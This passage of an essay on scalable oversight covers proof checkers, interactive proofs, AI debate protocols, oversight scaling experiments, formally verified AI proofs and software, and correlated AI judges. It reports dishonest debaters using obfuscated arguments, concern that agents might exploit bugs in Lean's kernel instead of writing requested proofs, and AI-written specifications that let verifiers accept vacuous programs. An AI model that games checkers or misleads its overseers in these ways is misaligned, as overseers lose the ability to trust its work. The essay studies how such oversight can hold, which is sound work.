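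The obvious reply is that the general statement is what people mean by consistency. Read as a statement about the ordinary whole numbers, Con(PA) means exactly that no derivation ends in 0 = 1. Artemov agreed with this reading in a 2019 reply to a critic, but thought it unsuitable for questions about what PA can prove. Non-standard models explain why PA fails to prove Con(PA), but they do not change what we mean by it. Artemov (2025), in *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency*, even gives some evidence for the usual view. The paper expresses "every statement on the list is true" as a single formula of arithmetic, which PA proves equivalent to Con(PA). So PA cannot prove that the whole list is true, even though it proves every item on it.

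The mathematician Timothy Chow objected in *Forward* (2019), a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, that logicians had long known similar results about parts of a system and that Artemov's version offered no new philosophical insight. The philosopher Richard Kimberly Heck raised a more damaging problem in the exchange *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* (2019). PA with the added axiom "0 = 1" is plainly inconsistent. Yet by the argument that Weaver used, even a fairly weak system of arithmetic proves that, for every number, this inconsistent system proves that the number does not code a proof of 0 = 1. Since an inconsistent system provably has this property, the property gives little assurance that a system is consistent.

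Artemov replied that Heck had misunderstood the proposal and that his own paper had rejected the notion Heck was criticising. Heck (2019) answered that Artemov's proof was just an informal proof of the same thing. In the 2026 survey, Artemov acknowledges that "gerrymandered" selectors can produce the required proofs even for an inconsistent system, by exploiting its contradiction. To exclude them, he also requires a sound informal argument that the system is consistent. The formal proof then confirms that this argument uses no assumptions from outside the system. He adds that the usual approach needs informal judgment too, since logicians must decide that Con(PA) expresses consistency and that certain artificial substitutes, which PA does prove, do not.

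That is a fair point about what formulas mean, but it doesn't solve the overseer's original problem. The informal argument depends on the axioms of PA being true, and anyone who already accepts this can conclude that PA is consistent without the selector. A certificate written in PA gives little help to someone who doubts the axioms, because PA would also prove the certificate correct if PA were inconsistent.

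Even on Artemov's terms, an overseer can certify few systems stronger than their own. Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently noticed in 2019 that PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA), or of any system that contains it. Gadsby explains that this is because PA has a selector proof that a system W is consistent exactly when PA proves "if PA is consistent, then W is consistent". PA itself meets this condition, since any system proves "if PA is consistent, then PA is consistent". Some systems slightly stronger than PA also meet it, but ZFC does not, so the overseer who accepts only PA still cannot certify the AI system that reasons in set theory.

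Artemov's result does not affect Lucas's claim that a consistent machine fails to prove some truth, because a machine that lists the theorems of PA never lists Con(PA). But it shows that the machine can reproduce part of the human argument for PA's consistency, which is that the axioms are true and the rules preserve truth. Both the person and PA can apply this argument to any given derivation. The person then concludes that no derivation contains a contradiction, which requires a trust in the axioms that PA cannot justify.

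An overseer only needs to read the last line of a single derivation to see whether it is 0 = 1. Consistency matters to an overseer because it covers the derivations nobody has looked at yet.

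## How a weak checker can check a strong machine

An overseer who cannot certify a stronger machine in advance can still check its answers one at a time, and checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. He reportedly spent three years of Sundays looking for these factors, but anyone who can do long multiplication can confirm them in a few minutes without knowing how he found them.

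### Proof checkers

Mathematical proofs are also easier to check than to find, provided someone writes out every step. David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones (Nesterov, *Can AI truly prove anything?*, 2026). For example, if A and "A implies B" are both on the list, B may come next. A proof checker can confirm this by comparing strings of symbols, without having to choose the next statement, which is the hard part of finding a proof.

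The checker can therefore be far less capable than whoever wrote the proof, and nobody has to trust the writer. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that a language model can harmlessly "hallucinate nonsense" while writing a proof, because the checker rejects the result and the model has to try again. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every proof, and if the kernel is correct, it will reject an invalid proof even when the AI system that wrote it is full of errors.

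Formal proofs are long, however. Computer scientists measure this with the de Bruijn factor (Computational Complexity blog, 2026), the ratio of a formal proof's length to that of the human original. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem ran to 129 pages, and experts needed months to verify it. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude wrote a complete version in Lean in 11 days, working largely on its own. That version has 13 million lines, about 100,000 for each page of Wiles's paper, partly because it also has to prove results that Wiles could cite.

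Checking so much code takes a powerful computer but no mathematical insight. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his Xena blog, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard describes trying to compile Claude's proof. His own machine ran out of memory, and the job succeeded only after Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

An error in the checker could let a false proof through. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that for many years researchers found very few serious errors in Lean's kernel. In 2026 AI models became good at finding them, and a short spike of discoveries followed in Lean and other proof checkers. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such an error instead of writing the requested proof, but Breitner had not seen any agent try this without being told to.

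One defence is to run several checkers written by different people, in the hope that they do not share the same error. Breitner counts 36 checkers for Lean. He also built one called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it never accepts a false statement. That proof relies on the axioms of set theory, so people still need some outside reason to accept them.

### Questioning a stronger prover

Some claims may have no written proof short enough to check. For example, a panel of 100 on-off switches has more than 10³⁰ combinations of positions, so if a machine claims to have counted the combinations that a certain rule allows, nobody can repeat the count. In the 1980s computer scientists began to study interactive proofs, in which a verifier with limited time questions a prover with unlimited computing power. The verifier chooses questions at random, so a dishonest prover cannot prepare for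 them.

A panel with three switches, x, y and z, is enough to show the method. Write 1 for on and 0 for off, and suppose the rule allows a combination if z is on and at least one of x and y is on. The expression

(x + y − xy) × z

equals 1 for the allowed combinations and 0 for the others. Adding up its values therefore gives the number of allowed combinations, which is 3. The verifier can confirm this total without going through all eight combinations. The trick is to put numbers other than 0 and 1 into the expression, even though they no longer stand for the position of a switch. To keep the numbers small, both parties use only remainders after division by 101.

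1. The prover claims that the total is 3. To support this, the prover adds up the expression over both values of y and z, leaves x open, and sends the result, x + 1. The verifier tries x = 0 and x = 1 and gets 1 + 2 = 3, as claimed.
2. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 5. Since 5 + 1 = 6, the prover now has to justify a total of 6 when x is 5. The prover leaves y open and sends 5 − 4y. The verifier tries y = 0 and y = 1 and gets 5 + 1 = 6.
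3. The verifier picks 7 for y. This gives 5 − 28 = −23, which counts as 78 because −23 + 101 = 78. The prover leaves z open and sends 78z, and the verifier gets 0 + 78 = 78.
4. The verifier picks 3 for z. 78 × 3 = 234, which leaves a remainder of 32. The verifier then puts 5, 7 and 3 into the original expression and gets −69, which also counts as 32. The two results match, so the verifier accepts the claim.

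Suppose a dishonest prover claims that the total is 4. The honest reply in step 1, x + 1, would give 3, so the prover has to send a different expression, such as 2x + 1, which gives 1 + 3 = 4. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, and these two meet only at x = 0. If the verifier picks 5, the prover has to defend a total of 11 when the true total is 6. Each later round gives the prover one more chance that the verifier will pick a number where the false and true lines meet. If that never happens, the verifier catches the false claim in the last step by calculating the original expression directly. The prover's chance of success is at most 3 in 101, and the verifier can make it arbitrarily small by using a larger prime number than 101.

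For 100 switches the verifier needs only 100 rounds. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan discovered this method, and Adi Shamir soon extended it to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of questions whose answers a verifier can check by questioning a prover, in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes. One such question is whether the first player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. All known methods of answering this take time that grows exponentially with the size of the board. But a verifier who plays Hex badly can find out who wins by questioning a perfect player, even if that player would prefer to lie.

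### Two provers and the halting problem

A verifier can check even more by questioning two provers separately, as a detective might question two suspects, and comparing their answers. Zhengfeng Ji, Anand Natarajan, Thomas Vidick, John Wright and Henry Yuen studied provers who cannot communicate but share entangled particles. When the provers measure these particles, their results can be correlated in ways that no earlier agreement could produce, but they cannot use the particles to send each other messages.

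The verifier can use the provers' entanglement to check them, even though it might seem to help dishonest provers coordinate their lies. The verifier can test whether the provers measured their particles as instructed, and use those measurements to make them generate their own questions, which can be far longer than any the verifier would have time to write. By applying this technique repeatedly, Ji and colleagues proved in 2020 that MIP* = RE. MIP* is the class of questions whose answers a verifier can check in this way. RE is the class of questions for which a search will eventually confirm the answer if it is "yes", including whether a program stops.

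If a program stops, the provers can always convince the verifier that it does. If it runs forever, no strategy gives them more than a 50% chance of convincing the verifier that it stops, and the verifier can make that chance tiny by repeating the test. The verifier could also confirm that a program stops by running it, but even a short program can run for longer than the age of the universe before it stops. The verifier's work in the test depends on the program's length, not on how long it runs.

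The verifier is protected against false claims no matter what the provers can compute, even if they could solve the halting problem. So a gap in ability as large as the one Lucas and Penrose claimed between people and machines would not by itself determine who can check whom. If people did have this advantage, a limited machine could still check some of the claims they made using it.

The theorem has limited use for safety. The provers can convince the verifier that a program stops, but they have no general method for convincing it that a program runs forever. Safety claims are usually of the second kind, because they are claims that something never happens. If such a claim has a proof in ZFC, the provers can show that the proof exists, because a program that searches for it will stop. The verifier must still accept ZFC to conclude that the claim is true. Nobody can carry out the full protocol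 with present technology, and it would fail if the provers could communicate.

### Debate between AI systems

Interactive proofs were one inspiration for *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), in which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training two AI systems to argue before a human judge, who would reward the more convincing one. They hoped honesty would be the winning strategy because it is harder to defend a lie than to expose one.

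Suppose the two systems disagree about the result of a calculation with a million steps. The judge asks each of them for the intermediate result halfway through. If they agree, the disagreement comes from the second half, and otherwise it comes from the first. The judge then asks about the middle of that half, and continues in the same way. After 20 rounds only one disputed step is left, and the judge can check it by hand. As long as one system has done the calculation correctly and reports it honestly, the judge reaches the right result after checking only one of the million steps.

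Irving and colleagues showed that a judge with limited time could reach the right answer to any question in PSPACE if the debaters were perfect. This assumes that the honest debater can always find the flaw in a false argument. In a small experiment, two programs argued about the identity of a handwritten digit by revealing one pixel of the image at a time to a third program, the judge. With six pixels in all, the judge's accuracy was 88.9%, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were random.

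Beth Barnes and Christiano later described how a dishonest debater could exploit the assumption about finding flaws. Suppose a debater claims that an enormous number is prime. The debater divides all its possible factors into a thousand ranges and claims that each one contains no factor. The opponent may know from a quick test that the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal the factors, so the opponent may have no idea which of the thousand claims is false. In this case the opponent could show the judge the test, but other false arguments may have no such shortcut. Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments.

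*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, describes a form of debate in which the honest debater can win with a reasonable amount of computing even if the dishonest one uses exponentially more. The judge checks only a few steps, however long the argument is. The method assumes that the question can be answered by a step-by-step procedure that is short enough for the honest debater to carry out and that combines steps people can judge. If those judgments are uncertain, small changes in them must not have a large effect on the outcome. The method therefore does not cover an AI system that has reached the right answer but cannot break its reasons into such steps.

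The same three researchers addressed obfuscated arguments in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One system, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives a probability for each. The prover then has to pick one of these probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that smaller claim. The estimator only has to give probabilities that the prover cannot show to be wrong, and does not have to find the flaw in a false argument.

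This protocol assumes what the researchers call stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims do not greatly change the probability of the main one. An argument that needs a thousand independent steps to all be right is not stable. If each step is 99.9% likely to be right, the whole argument has only about a 37% chance of being right. The honest side needs a stable argument, and some true claims may not have one.

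### Experiments with weaker judges

These theorems describe ideal debaters and judges, so researchers have also tested actual ones. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels, David Baek, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark measured how an overseer's success changes as the system it oversees becomes more capable. They rated AI models with the Elo system from chess, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to win about 91% of the points. The models competed in four games: judging debates, finding backdoors in code, a wargame, and Mafia, a party game about identifying secret enemies.

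The researchers then used the results to model a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. For a final system 400 points above the first overseer, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the backdoor game and 9.4% in the wargame. The rates fell further for stronger systems, and a company that relied on any of the four would be taking a large risk. Weak overseers in these games had nothing like a proof checker to rely on, and their success depended heavily on the form of the task.

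Human judges have done better with debate than with a single adviser. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025) asked people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Some judges read a debate between two AI systems, and others consulted one AI system that argued for one side. Judges who read debates were about 10% more accurate overall. The improvement was largest among people with mainstream views, but sceptics who started with the wrong answer also moved towards the right one. AI judges given human-like personas were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

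Earlier experiments had used long stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) had people argue for different answers to questions about a story, and judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing from a single adviser. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help, and weaker AI judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48%. A simple program marked the quotations that appeared in the story, so the judges did not have to trust the debaters to quote accurately.

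Whether debate helps is less clear when the debaters reason better than the judge but have no extra information. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested weak AI judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and coding. Debate beat the single adviser on all of them, but on tasks without hidden texts it did not consistently beat the judge answering alone. Overseers of a stronger system will often face this harder situation, because they may have all the relevant code and still not understand it.

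### The AI proofs of 2026

In mathematics, weak checkers have already confirmed work that few people could have produced or even read. In September 2026 the AI company OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). The proof shows that a smooth outside force can make the equations of fluid flow produce infinite speeds. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists this result among the theorems with formal proofs. In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof that needs no outside force. It also has a computer-checkable version, according to Terence Tao's blog post on the result.

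On October 6 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, no fast method can do even slightly better than the standard approximate solutions unless P = NP. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that this proof also has a version in Lean. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on November 20, and machine-checked versions exist for all three results.

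OpenAI released the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture as part of a much larger set of papers. Xena counts 722, fewer than half of which came with Lean code. The rest had not been checked by computer in the same way, and OpenAI has since retracted three of those because of a sign error.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the clearest case of checking without understanding. Maier notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that there was no paper to read, only source code. Alpöge wrote that a conventional version would be a "huge, unreadable document", and expects others to simplify the argument. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein describes checking the proof on his university's computers. All 175,187 files compiled, and a search for unproved assumptions found only Lean's three standard axioms.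 An independent checker then confirmed the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the main results depend on.

Rubinstein also began writing an explanation for human readers, with the help of three AI systems. Two days after the proof came out, his draft was 265 pages long and still relied on 13 hypotheses, stated in conventional mathematical language, without proving them. He had confirmed that the theorem was true well before he could explain why.

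Rubinstein used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to run his checks, even though Claude had helped find the proof. He published the scripts, so anyone can repeat the checks without Claude. Having to rely on the agent's report would be a serious weakness. The Lean and Mathlib communities also exported the proof as plain data before checking it, so that malicious code hidden in the source files could not interfere.

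### Proofs about software

The same division of labour works for programs. In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) explains that such proofs used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most projects.

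The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any of them makes it crash. A fuzz test can only find errors on the inputs it tries. The researchers turned each test into a formal statement that the program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on every input smaller than 64 megabytes. Claude wrote the proofs, which total 180 million lines (Smith 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), and the kernel of the proof checker Rocq, formerly called Coq, checked them. OpenNET, a Russian technology news site, reports that the work also uncovered hundreds of errors that fuzz tests had missed, including one in the widely used library libexpat that let certain inputs overflow the program's memory.

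EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out the limits of these guarantees. The guarantees cover 239 ways of running the libraries, on a mathematical model of one type of processor and of the Linux operating system. If a real computer behaves differently from the model, the proof does not apply to it. The libraries may also contain other kinds of errors, since a program can return a wrong answer without crashing.

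*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar project at Google DeepMind on the software behind the messaging service Signal. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof in Lean, covering properties such as whether past messages stay secret if an attacker later steals a key. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that describe the processor and state what the software should do. Lean cannot check whether those lines are right, so people have to examine them, but there is only one such line for every 250 lines of proof.

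### What the statement leaves out

A valid formal proof may establish the wrong statement, as in Claude's failed first attempt at Gödel's second theorem. Xena gives a two-line Lean example that looks like Fermat's last theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The Lean version also allows 0, so it is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a properly formed statement. The checker would reject any attempted proof of it, but could accept a proof of a statement that an error had made too weak rather than false.

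Besides the vetted statement of the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge's release included statements of more general results, which Alpöge and Claude had written themselves. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through these clause by clause and shows that small changes would make some of them false. In two cases, replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to" would admit exceptions.

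Other statements are much harder to read. Lean's library still lacks many of the definitions needed to state the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem, and Xena describes a formal statement that requires more than 10,000 additional lines. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof fills thousands of journal pages. The formal statement of the theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He considers the proof the best evidence that the definitions are right, since a mistake in them would probably have made the theorem false and therefore unprovable.

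Sometimes the code does not state the paper's main theorem. Xena reports that this is true for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with checked code could still assume that the code proves the conjecture.

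The gap can be wider in software, because the AI system that writes the program may also write the requirements. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude write solutions to simple programming problems in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On one set of problems, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the solutions, but 94.7% of the accepted solutions contained no requirement about what the result should be, and only 1.9% referred to a separate specification. The verifier worked correctly and confirmed, for example, that the programs would finish, but in most cases it had no claim about the result to check.

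A proof can be useful even without a reference, as Vempaty and colleagues point out, because a programmer can write a useful requirement directly into the code. But having a reference does not guarantee a good specification. Their own system always required one, yet between 11% and 15% of the programs it approved failed tests it had not been given. In their example, a program should find the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result not be negative, a program that always returns 0 passes, even for the list 5, 3, 7.

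Some of this work can be automated. A program can compare a theorem with a vetted statement, as the Lean and Mathlib communities did, or test whether a specification rejects answers known to be wrong. An AI system can also read a formal statement and point out where it seems to differ from the informal one. A proof checker cannot check whether a statement means what mathematicians mean, because one side of that comparison is not written in a formal language, but Artificial Wasteland goes too far in claiming that no machine can. A person who makes the comparison relies on knowledge of the subject and careful reading, and does not need to see the truth of a Gödel sentence.

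People also have to decide which axioms to accept. One of the three axioms behind the Riemann proof is a form of the axiom of choice, which some mathematicians reject. A checker can list the axioms behind a theorem, and a reader who rejects one can look for a proof that avoids it.

Overseers often have to judge things that nobody has formally defined, such as whether an action is harmful, a report is honest or medical advice is good. Even if a company has proved that its coding agent never deletes a database without an engineer's approval, the engineer has to decide whether a particular database is still needed. The engineer may have only the agent's explanation and a second system's criticism to go on, and a few minutes to read them.

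## Whose judgment to trust when humans and AI disagree

Suppose a coding agent asks permission to delete a database that it considers unnecessary, and the engineer thinks the company still needs it. Someone who says that the engineer's judgment should prevail could mean any of three things:

- People are better judges than machines in principle, because a person with unlimited time could recognise truths that no machine could.
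- People are better judges of this kind of question now, so engineers at this company are right about databases more often than this agent is.
- People should have the final say, whoever is right more often.

Lucas and Penrose argued only that people are better than machines in principle. Even if they had succeeded, the company would not know whether an engineer with ten minutes to spare is right more often than the agent. The company also would not know who should decide, since people often have the right to make a decision that someone else would make better.

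The failure of the Gödelian arguments does not show that machines are better judges, either. If someone argues that a bridge is safe because it is green, we can reject the argument without concluding that the bridge is unsafe. The main objection to Lucas is that he cannot know that the machine he faces is consistent, which is not evidence that a machine has judged anything well.

Even if someone proved mechanism, we would not know whose judgment to trust when a person and an AI system disagree. The Turing machine that matched the idealised human mind might be nothing like any AI system that companies have built. Being a Turing machine does not make a system reliable, since a program that answers "yes" to every question is also a Turing machine. The proof would not make people less reliable either, because a radiologist would miss as many tumours as before. We have to test people and AI systems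 to find out how reliable they are.

### Testing a judge

One way to test a checker is to plant errors and count how many it finds. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by altering the text and others by deleting something important. Litvak then gave the papers to several versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini and to two commercial reviewing tools. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the errors, and the worst caught 30.

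We also need to know how many of a checker's criticisms are correct, since a checker could find more errors just by making more criticisms. Litvak did not measure this, and the systems that caught more errors also tended to make more comments. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a tool based on GPT-5 that looks for mistakes in published AI research. Human experts examined 316 of the mistakes it reported and confirmed 83.2% of them.

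A high average score can also hide unreliability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that people find easy, written in groups of four close variants. One question shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

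The researchers built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong, so these figures are not error rates for everyday use. They still show that success on very hard problems does not guarantee success on easy ones. Kelly and colleagues contrast these mistakes with the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

People have weaknesses too. *FlowBench* (2026) tests people and models on where objects are after something has moved. People were right 84% of the time when the movement did not affect the answer, but only 68.5% of the time when it did. GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than people in every category of one part of the test, while people beat all the base models in the other part. People and models answered different selections of questions, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to call either better at spatial judgment in general.

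Skill at solving problems does not guarantee skill at checking solutions. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) tested thirteen models on engineering problems about the forces in trusses, the frameworks of bars that support many roofs and bridges. The models that solved the most problems were not necessarily the most reliable at judging students' work. An organisation choosing an overseer should therefore test how well candidates judge the work of others.

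### What human referees miss

Mathematicians rely on referees to check proofs before publication, and the proof of the Kepler conjecture was one of the hardest to check. According to the conjecture, no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74%. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998 that combined a long text with more than 180,000 lines of computer code.

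Twelve referees worked for years on the proof of the Kepler conjecture, until they "became exhausted and quit", as Hales (2024) recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*. Much of the checking took place in a three-year seminar. According to the journal editors, quoted in *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2009), every specific claim the referees examined in detail was essentially correct, and they were strongly convinced that the approach was sound, but they could not reliably check every step. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015) reports that the proof appeared in full in 2006 without complete certification from the referees.

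The referees were right about the theorem, but they missed a gap in the proof. Hales and colleagues found it while rewriting the proof in enough detail for a computer to check, and they had to supply a new argument. A large collaboration finished the formal proof in 2014, after about 20 years' worth of work. The formal proof still depended partly on human care, because the researchers used two proof assistants and translated a result from one to the other by hand. Hales calls this translation the weakest link in the project.

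Most papers get much less attention. *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026) lists four economic theory papers with flawed results that referees missed, and suggests, from personal experience, that few referees in the field read proofs. Rivin (2025), in *From Euler to Today*, ran an automated search for errors in more than 65,000 mathematics papers. It flagged 6.1% of papers in category theory and 11.4% in dynamical systems, as well as seven papers by the eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler. These percentages do not measure how often referees fail, because some flags may be false alarms and not all the papers had been refereed.

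Refereeing may become harder as AI systems write more of the papers. The mathematician Terence Tao told Live Science that AI-generated arguments "will always look convincing", whether they are right or wrong. So a referee can no longer treat a polished argument as a sign that its author took care.

### AI judges that make the same mistakes

Developers often use AI models to judge the outputs of other models, and they trust a verdict more when several judges agree. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested how strongly such agreement indicates that a verdict is correct. Each judge picked the better of two answers to the same prompt, and the researchers already knew which answer was correct.

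Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right 91% to 93% of the time. A majority vote among them was right 93.3% of the time, hardly better than a single judge. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 98% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have with independent errors.

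The researchers express the loss with a formula. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. The correlation for these three judges was 0.56, so they were worth 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 independent judges. Choosing judges from different companies did not help, since their errors were about as strongly correlated as those of judges from the same company.

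The leading models shared far fewer errors with smaller open-weight models, which anyone can download. But a panel that gave equal votes to six leading and five smaller models was right 91.5% of the time, less often than the three leading models on their own, because less accurate judges can outvote more accurate ones.

The systems in Litvak's experiment also tended to miss the same errors. Together they caught 93 of the 100 planted errors. If their misses had been independent, they would almost certainly have caught all 100. The seven they all missed were deletions. For example, Litvak had removed from one paper the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system flagged the omission. Running the same model three times revealed no additional errors.

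Shared errors also distort how AI judges rate other models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrated models that were less accurate than they were, especially models from the same company. When the judge and the other model gave the same wrong answer, the judge marked it as correct.

### How a less accurate human can help

A person who makes more mistakes than an AI system can still improve a joint decision if the two make different mistakes. Suppose a company receives 1,000 requests to delete databases. An AI judges 900 of them correctly, and a human reviewer, who does not see the AI's verdicts, judges 800 correctly. When the two agree, the company accepts their verdict. When they disagree, it investigates, and we assume the investigation always finds the right answer.

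| | Errors are independent | Errors coincide |
|---|---|---|
| Both are right | 720 | 800 |
| Only the AI is right | 180 | 100 |
| Only the human is right | 80 | 0 |
| Both are wrong | 20 | 100 |

If the errors are independent, the human is right in 80% of the cases the AI gets wrong, as in the other cases. So 80 of the AI's 100 errors show up as disagreements. Investigating all 260 disagreements leaves 20 errors, which makes the joint decision right 98% of the time, compared with 90% for the AI alone.

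Now suppose that the human makes every error the AI makes, and 100 more. The human is still right 80% of the time and the AI 90%, but the company investigates 100 disagreements and finds that the AI was right in all of them. All 100 of the AI's errors remain, so the human has contributed nothing.

The company also needs a way to settle disagreements. If it could not investigate and knew only how accurate each judge was overall, it would do best to side with the AI every time, even if their errors were independent. But it might not need to investigate if the AI could flag the requests it was likely to get wrong. Suppose the AI flags 200 requests, and 80 of its 100 errors are among them. If the human decides those 200 and is right about 80% of them, the human makes 40 errors instead of the AI's 80, and the total falls from 100 to 60. This gain also disappears if the human makes the same mistakes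 as the AI.

Doctors and AI models have shown the same effect. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, combined diagnoses from physicians and five AI models on 2,133 written medical cases. Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician, but adding physicians' diagnoses improved the results even when all five models' diagnoses were already combined. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list, an individual physician named it 30% to 38% of the time.

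Those models, which included GPT-4, are now old, and newer ones may leave physicians fewer errors to correct. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with two groups of physicians on 40 cases, counting a group as right if more than half its members were. Claude was wrong about four cases. Before seeing its answers, both groups were also wrong about those four, so their majority verdicts could not have corrected any of Claude's errors. After seeing Claude's answers, the senior physicians solved one of the four.

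### When people follow the machine

The reviewer in the example decided without seeing the AI's verdict. Many real reviewers see it first, which can lead them to repeat the AI's errors. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Their accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when the suggestions were wrong. Experienced radiologists were also misled, but less so. In another experiment, recruiters with a better AI system read applications less carefully and did worse than recruiters with a deliberately flawed one. People can also give too little weight to an AI system that is right.

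These problems may help explain why teams of people and AI systems often disappoint. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did about half a standard deviation better than people alone. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, the team did about a third of a standard deviation worse than the better partner. AI agents carried out most of this analysis. The results also varied widely between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular task. But the same researchers had found a similar pattern for older kinds of AI. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example from that earlier work in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time, the team 69% and the person alone 55%.

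Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the earlier studies underestimate how well people can work with AI. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave any participants feedback on whether their answers were right, so most participants had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Teams whose human members received both feedback and explanations from the AI tended to do better than either the human or the AI alone, although the evidence is weak. Teams that received explanations without feedback did clearly worse than the better of the two alone. These results come from different studies, so something other than feedback may explain the difference.

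If feedback is the explanation, human oversight should work best where people soon find out whether they were right. An engineer who approves deleting a database may learn within a day that another team needed it, but someone who judges whether an AI system's research report is honest may never find out if they were right.

### Reasons for a human final say

If accuracy were all that mattered, an organisation could give each kind of decision to whichever tested better, people or machines. But there are other reasons to give people the final say, and they would hold even if machines were more accurate.

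People have authority over their own aims. A patient may have to choose between a treatment that offers a longer life and one that leaves them able to walk. An AI system might predict the results of both treatments better than any doctor, and even predict which one the patient will choose. The patient still has the right to choose, because it is their life and they may change their mind about what matters to them. Authority over their aims does not make the patient a better judge of how likely each treatment is to work.

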